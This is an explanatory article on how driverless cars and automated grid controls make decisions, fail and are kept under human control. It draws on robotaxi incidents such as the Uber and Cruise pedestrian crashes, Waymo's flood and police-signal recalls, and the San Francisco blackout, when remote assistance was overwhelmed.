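# Reliability and control of driverless cars and smart infrastructure

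## What does it mean for a car or a power grid to act without supervision?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, with nobody on board responsible for driving. Smart infrastructure is a looser term for physical networks, such as power grids, traffic signals and cooling plants, in which software monitors conditions and controls equipment automatically. Infrastructure has had automatic devices for more than a century, but driverless cars reached the public only in the last decade or so, mostly as robotaxis, which riders hail through a phone app and which arrive with an empty driver's seat or none at all.

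A car or power grid acts without supervision when no person checks each action before it takes effect. People still design these systems, set limits on them and can usually switch them off. But a car brakes for a pedestrian, and a power station opens a steam valve, before anybody could approve the action, so much depends on what the designers decided beforehand.

### One decision, from sensor to brake

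Take a car travelling at 13 metres per second, a little under 30 miles an hour, along a street of parked vans. A pedestrian walks towards the road from between two of the vans, 20 metres ahead. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

A driverless car's cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed directly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses all three, while Tesla relies on cameras. Perception software turns the raw data into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a metre from the kerb, moving towards the road at walking pace. It also works out where the car is, often by matching the sensor data against a stored map. Prediction software then estimates what each object might do next. For example, it might calculate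 an 80% chance that the pedestrian stops at the kerb and a 20% chance that they step out.

Planning software compares candidate paths and speeds and scores them for collision risk, traffic law, comfort and progress. In simplified form, the planner should slow here when p × H > D, where p is the chance that the pedestrian steps out, H the harm of the resulting collision and D the harm of the delay. H is so much larger than D that even a small p justifies braking. But a planner that braked however small p was would never get past a row of parked vans, so a limit on acceptable risk has to come from the engineers or the training data, long before the car meets this pedestrian.

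Control software converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle, measures what the car does and corrects any deviation. The whole cycle repeats, typically ten or more times a second.

A delay of less than a second can determine whether a car stops in time. The distance a car needs to stop is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 18 metres and stops 2 metres short of the pedestrian. If the perception software takes another 0.7 seconds to classify a half-hidden shape as a person, the car needs 27 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 9 metres per second, roughly 20 miles an hour. A remote operator watching a video feed could not reliably intervene in that time.

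Early driverless cars ran these stages as separate modules, each with an output that engineers could read. After a near miss, they could replay the log and see whether the detector had missed the pedestrian or the planner had misjudged the gap. But each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the object list has no field for a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, the planner cannot take that glance into account, and if the detector drops the pedestrian, later modules cannot recover the missing information.

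End-to-end training replaces the chain with a single neural network, which is software whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large number of numerical weights on examples. The network turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Training adjusts all the weights together according to the quality of the final driving, so subtle cues are more likely to affect the output. However, engineers may have no object list to inspect when something goes wrong. Tesla describes its software as end-to-end. In practice the two designs overlap, because developers can also train connected modules jointly and keep readable outputs between them. The choice of design also affects predictability less than one might expect, because the perception modules in the older design get their behaviour from training data too.

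### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, driver assistance technology may steer and brake, but a human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does the driving in limited conditions, and a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system needs no human to fall back on, as long as it stays within its set conditions. Level 5 would have no such conditions. For driverless cars, the boundary that matters most is between Levels 3 and 4. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" (ADS) from Level 3 upwards, but a narrower sense fits a robotaxi better, namely the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over.

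The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives, so the same model of car can operate with or without a supervising driver. An owner who switches on the "Supervised" version of Full Self-Driving in a Tesla Model Y is using driver assistance. Model Ys in Tesla's own robotaxi service in Dallas have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

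Companies tend to remove the human in stages. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon remove the specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and carry only its own employees before opening to the public. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, started in Santa Monica in November with staff and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

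This staging affects how to read the distances that companies advertise. Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, meaning miles with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle. In August, Baidu (2026), the Chinese technology company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, announced more than 350 million "autonomous" kilometres, including over 240 million that were fully driverless. A safety operator was presumably in the car for the rest.

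### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it cannot

The operating domain of an ADS (called the "operational design domain" in the industry) is the roads, weather, speeds and times in which its makers designed it to drive. The domain can shrink as well as grow. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that in November Waymo stopped carrying riders on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had just banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

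An operating domain is much harder to enforce when its boundaries move. Software can easily keep a car off freeways because the map marks them. But when a construction zone has moved overnight, the software has to detect from the car's own sensors that the car is about to leave the conditions its makers planned for.

When an automated driving system cannot continue, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A stop in a live traffic lane can qualify, even though it leaves people at risk. When at least 100 Apollo Go cars halted mid-road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some passengers hesitated to get out because of the traffic, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

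Instead of giving up, the software can send a query to remote assistance. Human staff answer the query, such as whether the car may cross a solid line to pass a stranded lorry, or suggest a path, while the ADS continues to do the driving. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the California regulator's data on Waymo for the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides. This is about one stop every 206 miles, and about 1,760 a day in one state. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the workload grew in step with the driving over that short span. A driverless fleet still needs many people, though they don't watch each car all the time.

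### How many driverless cars there are

Operators publish different figures, and some of the most eye-catching are poor measures of service. Texas keeps a public register of vehicles that companies have declared for driverless operation, but a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* tracked Tesla's entries from 739 on 9 October 2026 to 1,556 on 25 November, which put Tesla ahead of Waymo's last known count. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) compared the register's total for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, with the 518 Cybercabs that riders had logged on the road. Riders will have missed some, so the number in use lies between the two.

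Waymo also seems to have more vehicles registered in Texas than in service there. It had 1,321 registered on 17 November. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown that put roughly 500 across Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio on 1 September. Growth over those eleven weeks may explain part of the gap.

Waymo has the best figures on rides. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) gives the company's own count of more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* cites a later company announcement of 500,000, ten times the level of May 2024. The California data are firmer because they come from filings to a regulator. They show about 357,000 rides a week in that state alone in September, which suggests that the national total has since risen well above 500,000.

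Apollo Go's scale is harder to judge because Baidu's third-quarter results (2026) give distance instead of total rides, and their count of cities seems to include places such as London and Hong Kong where Apollo Go is still testing. Zoox is much smaller. It began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, days after the US road safety agency allowed commercial deployment of its vehicles, which have no human controls, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Its San Francisco rides were still free, pending state approval, when La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* described the service.

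| Operator | Vehicles | Cities | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 3,600 on 1 September 2026 (Herger); almost 4,000 once it served 15 cities (La Nación) | 15 in the US, October 2026 (Hong) | 500,000 paid rides a week, spring 2026 (Liberal.gr); 357,000 a week in California alone, September 2026 (Hubbard) |
| Apollo Go | More than 1,000 in Wuhan, April 2026 (Singh) | 30 worldwide, October 2026 (Baidu) | 34 million autonomous km, third quarter of 2026 (Baidu) |
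| Tesla | In Texas, registered: 1,107 Cybercabs, late November 2026 (Hale), and 734 Model Ys, 25 November (Tesla Mag) | 8, November 2026 (Tesla Mag) | 608,130 miles with no safety monitor in Dallas, 22 January to 18 October 2026 (Teslarati) |
| Zoox | About 100 (La Nación) | Public service in San Francisco and Las Vegas, November 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | More than 1 million riders in total by November 2026 (Los Angeles Times) |

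### Control loops in a power grid

A power station can act alone with far simpler equipment. The frequency of a grid's alternating current, 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe, falls when demand exceeds supply, because the extra load slows the generators. A device called a governor measures the frequency at a generator, compares it with the target and opens the steam or water valve in proportion to the shortfall. The added power raises the frequency, and the governor measures it again. Engineers call this repeating cycle a control loop.

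The governor raises a generator's output, as a share of its rated power, by the fall in frequency, as a share of 50 hertz, divided by a setting called the droop. If the droop is 5% and the frequency drops by 0.1 hertz, which is 0.2% of 50, output rises by 0.2/5, or 4%, so a 500-megawatt unit adds 20 megawatts. This takes seconds, and no operator approves it. The control loop can also do damage if the governor reacts too strongly or too late, because its correction then arrives when the frequency has already recovered and pushes it too far the other way. Engineers choose the droop partly to prevent this.

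A governor follows a fixed rule, so anyone who has the formula and the setting can calculate its response in advance. The same is true of a relay that disconnects a power line when the current passes a threshold, and of a traffic signal that stays green while a detector in the road registers more cars. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. In a cooling plant, it might set pumps and chillers using hundreds of sensor readings at once and find savings that no engineer had written down, but nobody can calculate its response to an unfamiliar situation from a formula.

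Much of the infrastructure that acts without supervision today follows fixed rules. For cars, developers have had to rely on training, because nobody has managed to write adequate rules for recognising a pedestrian. Systems that follow fixed rules are worrying too, because a rule that makes one device predictable is much less help in predicting how thousands of such devices will affect each other.

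### Reliability, safety and control

A system is reliable if it works as intended, safe if it avoids harm, and under control if people can direct or stop it. These properties often occur together, so it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Suppose a robotaxi meets fire hoses across a narrow street, finds no acceptable path and stops. It hits nothing and its passengers are unharmed, so the stopping function has been reliable. But an ambulance is now stuck behind the car, and the patient inside may come to serious harm that crash statistics would not record. Whether the situation is under control depends on how fast somebody can move the car. San Francisco officials already worry about stuck Waymo vehicles that occasionally need police or firefighters to intervene, Liberal.gr reports. A Zoox or a Cybercab has no steering wheel, so a firefighter could not steer it out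 of the way by hand.

People can also have control over a fleet without having control over a single car. Kelety quotes Californian authorities as saying that three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. Waymo said that its recent construction-zone encounters on that freeway involved no injuries or collisions. Within about a week, the regulator and the company had stopped driverless freeway rides in every city where they ran. That was quick for a regulator, but a fleet-wide measure that takes days does little for a road worker who has a few seconds to get one car to stop.

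## How does a single driverless car make a dangerous mistake?

A driverless car can make a dangerous mistake because of a fault or an insufficiency. In a fault, a part breaks or the code departs from its specification. For example, a radar unit fails, or a programming error makes the software read feet as metres. In an insufficiency, everything works as designed, but the design does not cover the situation. The car industry has one international standard for faults (ISO 26262) and another for insufficiencies (ISO 21448).

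Engineers guard against broken parts mainly by duplicating them. As an illustration, suppose a brake circuit fails on one trip in 10,000. If a second circuit fails just as often, and independently, both fail on about one trip in 100 million. But a second copy of the driving software does almost nothing against a design insufficiency, because both copies make the same decision in the same situation. Someone has to find and fix the insufficiency, often after a car has already encountered the situation on the road.

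The distinction is less clear for software that learns from data. A neural network that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat has not broken any rule its engineers wrote, so "insufficiency" is probably the better term.

In the US, a company that finds a safety defect of either kind has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, even if the remedy is a software update sent over the air. The company must state on the form what percentage of the vehicles have the defect. For a badly made bolt, this might be 1%. Waymo entered 100% when it recalled 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That figure rules out a broken part but not a coding error, which would also be in every copy of the software.

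### Losing track of a pedestrian

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, but it was not driverless because a safety operator sat behind the wheel.

The sensors had detected her several seconds before the impact. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did, it discarded the record of where she had been.

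That record matters because software works out an object's speed and direction by comparing its positions over time. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between two readings a tenth of a second apart, which can be hard to tell from measurement error. Over two seconds they move 2.8 metres, which is enough to make it obvious that they are crossing. Without that record, Uber's software relied on assumptions about each class of object. It sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as traffic that would keep to its lane, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late to stop. The designers had also not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

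A better classifier would have helped, and so would a tracker that kept her earlier positions when her label changed. From those positions, the software could have calculated that she was moving into the car's lane, even without classifying her correctly.

Driverless cars have also missed objects altogether. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes because their software failed to detect thin barriers such as chains and gates, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. No injuries were reported. A chain across a driveway is harder to detect than a bulkier object that poses the same danger, because it reflects few laser pulses and fills few pixels.

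### A wrong picture after an impact

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her several metres.

Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car made the dangerous movement because its software was designed to reach a minimal risk condition, in this case by pulling out of the traffic. This is usually sensible after a light side impact, but a car that has hit a person should normally stay where it is.

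This kind of mistake is hard to correct with better sensors alone, because outward-facing cameras and lidar detect little of what is under the car. A human driver who sees somebody fall in front of the bonnet knows roughly where that person must be, even when they are out of sight. Software needs an equivalent, such as a rule that a pedestrian who disappears at the moment of a collision may be under the vehicle.

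### Losing sight of a police officer

In Waymo's crash of 8 May 2026, a police officer's signal also seems to have still mattered after the officer went out of view. Police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and an officer signalled the Waymo car to stop. It stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. Once the way looked clear, the car entered the intersection and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* retells this sequence from Waymo's recall filing.

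An officer's gesture is hard for a driverless car to follow because it lasts a second or two but stays in force until another gesture replaces it. A traffic light is much easier because the car can check it again several times a second. Software that decides mostly from the current scene will handle the light well and will stop following the gesture as soon as a lorry passes in front of the officer. But if the software kept every gesture in force forever, a car told to stop would never move again after the officer walked away. The designers therefore have to decide when an instruction expires, including when the car cannot see whether the officer is still there.

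Waymo's crash report for a collision in Austin that month probably describes the same event, though the published copy does not show the exact date. The report, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries. Tow trucks removed both cars. The report describes police directing traffic and an officer directing the other car into the intersection. It describes the Waymo car only as stopping and then proceeding after cross traffic had cleared, and does not mention an officer telling it to stop. If this is the same crash, the report omits the fact that best explains it. The report also lists the location and conditions as within the operating domain.

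The recall that followed, number 26E087, appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall, in which Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses set off again while the red lights were still flashing. The cause was not necessarily the same in both recalls.

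### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to the filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, as WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports.

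Unlike in the chain and gate crashes, the perception software had at least partly worked here, but the car's response was too weak for the hazard. Waymo left the form's cause field blank, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but it is easy to see how a planner could slow when it should stop. Most water on a road is shallow, and slowing adds only a few seconds to the trip. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because somebody may run into the back of the car.

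Slowing, however, does little good if the water is deep. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that driving into deep water causes a harm of 100 at full speed and 80 at reduced speed, while stopping causes a harm of 2. If there is a 10% chance that the water is deep, slowing has an expected harm of 0.1 × 80 = 8, four times that of stopping. But if the software puts the chance at 1%, the expected harm of slowing falls to 0.8, and slowing looks better than stopping. A modest error about depth is enough to send the car into a flood, even though it has detected the water.

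WPXI reports that another empty Waymo car had already had to be pulled out of high water in San Antonio on 4 April. After the second incident, Waymo immediately used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars when and where faster roads were at higher risk of flooding. This kept cars away from some floods but was not the final remedy. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, Waymo still had to supply a description of that remedy.

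Such restrictions depend on predicting where the water will be. Later in May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company paused service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had previously believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

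### Bad decisions in ordinary traffic

Floods and police officers in the road are unusual, but cars from Avride, an Austin company whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, have crashed during routine driving. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 Avride crashes in Austin and Dallas since the beginning of December, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Investigators watched video of each crash and saw Avride cars merge into neighbouring lanes or vehicles, fail to slow behind other cars and hit stationary objects. According to the Dallas Observer, they wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". NHTSA may revise these early findings.

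A planner's assertiveness depends partly on the smallest gap it will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi is about to change lanes in front of a car travelling 3 metres per second faster. If the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 metres during the reaction and 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 metres during the braking, or 6 metres in total. A planner that requires 12 metres leaves a margin, but in dense traffic a gap that large may never appear. A planner that accepts 5 metres depends on the other driver reacting faster or braking harder.

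The video alone cannot always show whether a crash like this began in the planner. When a car fails to slow behind another, its planner may have left too small a gap, or its perception software may have overestimated the distance. Waymo gave both kinds of explanation for an earlier recall over closed freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

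A human was monitoring the Avride car in all 16 crashes. The count leaves out errors that the monitors caught in time, so it probably understates how often the software made a dangerous move. The crashes also suggest that a human monitor provides less protection than people might expect, at least when an error develops quickly.

### A child between queued cars

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, but it is not clear that the car made a mistake.

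The fullest official account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school camera. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger and was driving at 17 mph with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked, hit her with its front right side and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Unlike the Cruise car, the Waymo car did not then move off on its own. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

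Waymo says the car detected the girl immediately and had slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph when it hit her, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports. If so, braking had removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed. Waymo also claims that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her harder.

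That comparison presumably starts the human driver at 17 mph too, so it doesn't test whether 17 mph was too fast. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. The car could have stopped completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, in the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. If it had been going 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same spot, it would have stopped just short of the girl. This rough calculation assumes steady braking and relies on Waymo's own figure for the speed at impact.

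NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, according to the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened the case. In that document, NHTSA describes the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but in the NTSB's later account she crossed between vehicles in a queue. The difference could matter because a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time strongly suggests that a child may get out of one. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

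If the investigators conclude that the car should have been going slower, this would be a pure case of insufficiency. The car would have obeyed the speed limit, detected the child and braked hard, but still driven in a way its designers should have ruled out.

### How the mix of crashes differs from that of human drivers

Cases like these attract attention because they are strange, so they are a poor guide to typical driverless crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the types of crash that ADS vehicles and human drivers have. It takes the ADS crashes from incident reports that NHTSA requires operators to file, and the human crashes from a national sample of police-reported crashes, restricted to conditions like those in which ADS vehicles drive. A large language model used the operators' descriptions to sort the ADS crashes into the national sample's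 categories.

Operators must report even trivial contacts, most of which would never reach the police. Jang therefore filtered the ADS crashes by severity (an injury, a tow or an airbag) and by whether a reasonable person would have called the police. He claimed a difference only if it appeared under both filters. Of 2,450 incidents between 2021 and 2026, 828 fell in 2021 to 2024, the years that the human data also cover, and at most 576 of those involved driverless cars.

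Two differences between driverless and human crashes were well supported. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. For crashes involving a single vehicle, such as running into a pole, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The second difference is not very surprising, because drunkenness and fatigue cause some single-vehicle crashes by human drivers but don't affect software.

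In rear-end crashes that passed the severity filter, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. This comparison could make driverless cars look safer than they are if they brake abruptly and so cause other drivers to hit them. Jang checked for this by looking at how often the driverless car was already stationary at impact, and found no excess in rear-end crashes, which is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive.

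These results do not show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Suppose 20 out of every 100 crashes by human drivers involve a single vehicle. If two ADS fleets drive the same distance, and one has 5 single-vehicle crashes out of 50 while the other has 20 out of 200, both have half the human share, but the second fleet crashes four times as often. Jang had no mileage data for most operators, so he could not tell such fleets apart.

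The single-vehicle finding is also more secure than the finding about turns across a path. The language model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors makes that difference larger. For turns across a path, the reports contain no independent record to check the labels against. Even at a rough upper limit based on recorded vehicle movements, these crashes were still less common for ADS vehicles in most comparisons, but not when Jang reweighted the human data to match the places and conditions of ADS driving. An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found accidents almost twice as likely for automated vehicles when turning, though it included driver-assistance systems and asked a different question.

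Tows can make a driverless car's crash look more severe than it was, because operators often tow the car when it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. If any tow counted as a sign of severity, severe reversing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crash qualified as severe because of a tow, and the difference disappeared.

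The results mostly concern Waymo, which accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under the broader of Jang's two definitions and nearly all of them under the stricter one. They also come from the operators' own descriptions. Damage locations showed that the ADS vehicle struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the operators' text. Jang therefore used the damage locations for his rear-end result.

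## What happens when hundreds of driverless cars stop at once?

When hundreds of driverless cars stop at once, they block traffic, including ambulances and fire engines, and all need help from the same small group of people. One stopped car is usually just a nuisance, because somebody can resolve the problem remotely or drive out to fetch the car. But the cars in a fleet share software, a phone network, a cloud service and often a city, so trouble with any of these can stop many of them within minutes.

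### Why failures come together

Common-cause failure is the failure of many units from one shared cause. An illustrative fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, shows how much it matters. If the failures are independent, one car will fail about every ten hours on average. At least two will fail in the same hour about once every nine days, at least three about once every nine months, and at least four about once every 30 years. The chance that 100 will fail in the same hour is a decimal that starts with about 260 zeros.

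Suppose all 1,000 cars also depend on one cloud service, which has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour and strands a tenth of the fleet when it does. A hundred cars will stop together about once every 14 months. Yet the average car's failure rate rises only from 10 to 11 per 100,000 hours, so an engineer who studied the cars one at a time would hardly notice. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the beta factor. It is 1 in 11 in this example, but it is hard to estimate in practice because large shared failures are too rare to provide enough data.

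A backup helps only if it does not share the cause. A car with a second phone network is no better off in a blackout if the masts of both networks lose power. (Devices on a power grid that switch off at the same threshold can fail together for much the same reason.)

Cars can also stop together even when none of them has broken down. They may all need the same limited help at once, or one stopped car may block the next. Both seem to have happened in San Francisco.

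### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of its customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of the dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

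Waymo explained the stoppage three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car would occasionally send a request to remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

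*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is more than one long stop for every five dark signals crossed, although some of the cars may have been stuck behind other vehicles instead of waiting for an answer. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it was probably counting stops, since one car can stop several times in an evening. Waymo had a little over 2,500 vehicles nationwide at the time, across five metropolitan areas, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

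SFCTA reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and he kept texting over the next three hours.

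Waymo has a hotline for emergency crews, but it failed too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes to reach a person. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This made the hotline a poor backup, because it failed for the same reason as the cars.

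Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Waymo says it did this while city officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. The magazine Fast Company later examined hundreds of pages of city records. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the magazine's findings, reports that the mayor had demanded the pause. Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

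### How the queue gets out of hand

Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it had for the cars on the road, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 800 cars are out in a blackout, each can drive for 6 minutes before it needs to ask for help, and 40 staff take 2 minutes per request. The staff can answer 40/2 = 20 requests a minute. Once they are all busy, each car gets an answer every 800/20 = 40 minutes on average. It drives for 6 of those minutes and waits for the other 34, including the 2 minutes it takes staff to handle its request. At any moment, 34/40 of the fleet, or 680 cars, are stopped.

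On an ordinary day, 40 people would be far too many. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance about once every 206 miles, or perhaps every ten hours of city driving. At that rate, 800 cars would make just over one request a minute, and fewer than three of the 40 staff would be busy at a time. A company that based its staffing on ordinary days could cut the team by three-quarters without noticeable delays, and would discover only in an emergency that it had too few staff.

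Doubling the staff to 80 would reduce the wait to 800/40 − 6 = 14 minutes. Taking half the cars off the road would have the same effect, so an early pause helps a lot, provided that the cars can still find somewhere to park. Doubling the driving time between requests to 12 minutes only reduces the wait from 34 minutes to 28, because the staff are still fully occupied. The queue almost disappears once the cars can drive for 38 minutes between requests, over six times the original time.

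The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noted that some robotaxis in the pictures from San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Smith suspected that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. If five cars are stuck in a line and the front car is last in the queue for help, staff who work strictly in order will first answer four cars that cannot move, and some of those may have to ask again once the road is clear. Waymo has since set up a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

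### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote assistants advise the car but do not drive it. Waymo has such staff in the US and abroad, and GSMinfo reports that some work in the Philippines. A Waymo spokesperson said in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that the company requires remote assistants to have a car or van licence and reviews their records for traffic violations and driving-related convictions. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase its capacity.

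Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, has called the use of overseas staff a safety issue, partly because the information they receive could be out of date. How much a delay matters depends on what the staff are doing. If a video feed lags by half a second, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second is 2.5 metres ahead of where the screen shows them. That would be serious for somebody steering the car remotely, but it matters much less if the car is standing still and checks the road with its own sensors before moving off. Longer delays caused by overload are probably more dangerous. If staff take half an hour to answer a car's request to cross a dark intersection, a police officer may be in front of the car by then, and the request will be out of date.

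Losing the connection altogether is worse than overload, because extra staff can't help. Smith pointed out that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received remote help. He didn't know whether they had a backup, such as access to several phone networks or an alternative to phone networks.

He also raised the possibility that staff could reach the cars but the cars rejected every suggestion. Waymo's account points to a backlog instead. Still, the risk exists in any system that lets the car reject suggestions. This ability can prevent a tired assistant from sending a car into the path of a bus, but it also means the ADS could reject the only suggestion that would get the car out of the way.

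A lack of human judgement can leave even a single car stuck. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting. The car had got stuck between two things it was trying to do at once, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of AI in physical machines, told Axios that human drivers are very good at muddling through novel and uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst. Remote assistance is supposed to supply that ability, but a disaster creates novel situations all over a city at the same time, so many cars need human judgement at once and each can get less of it.

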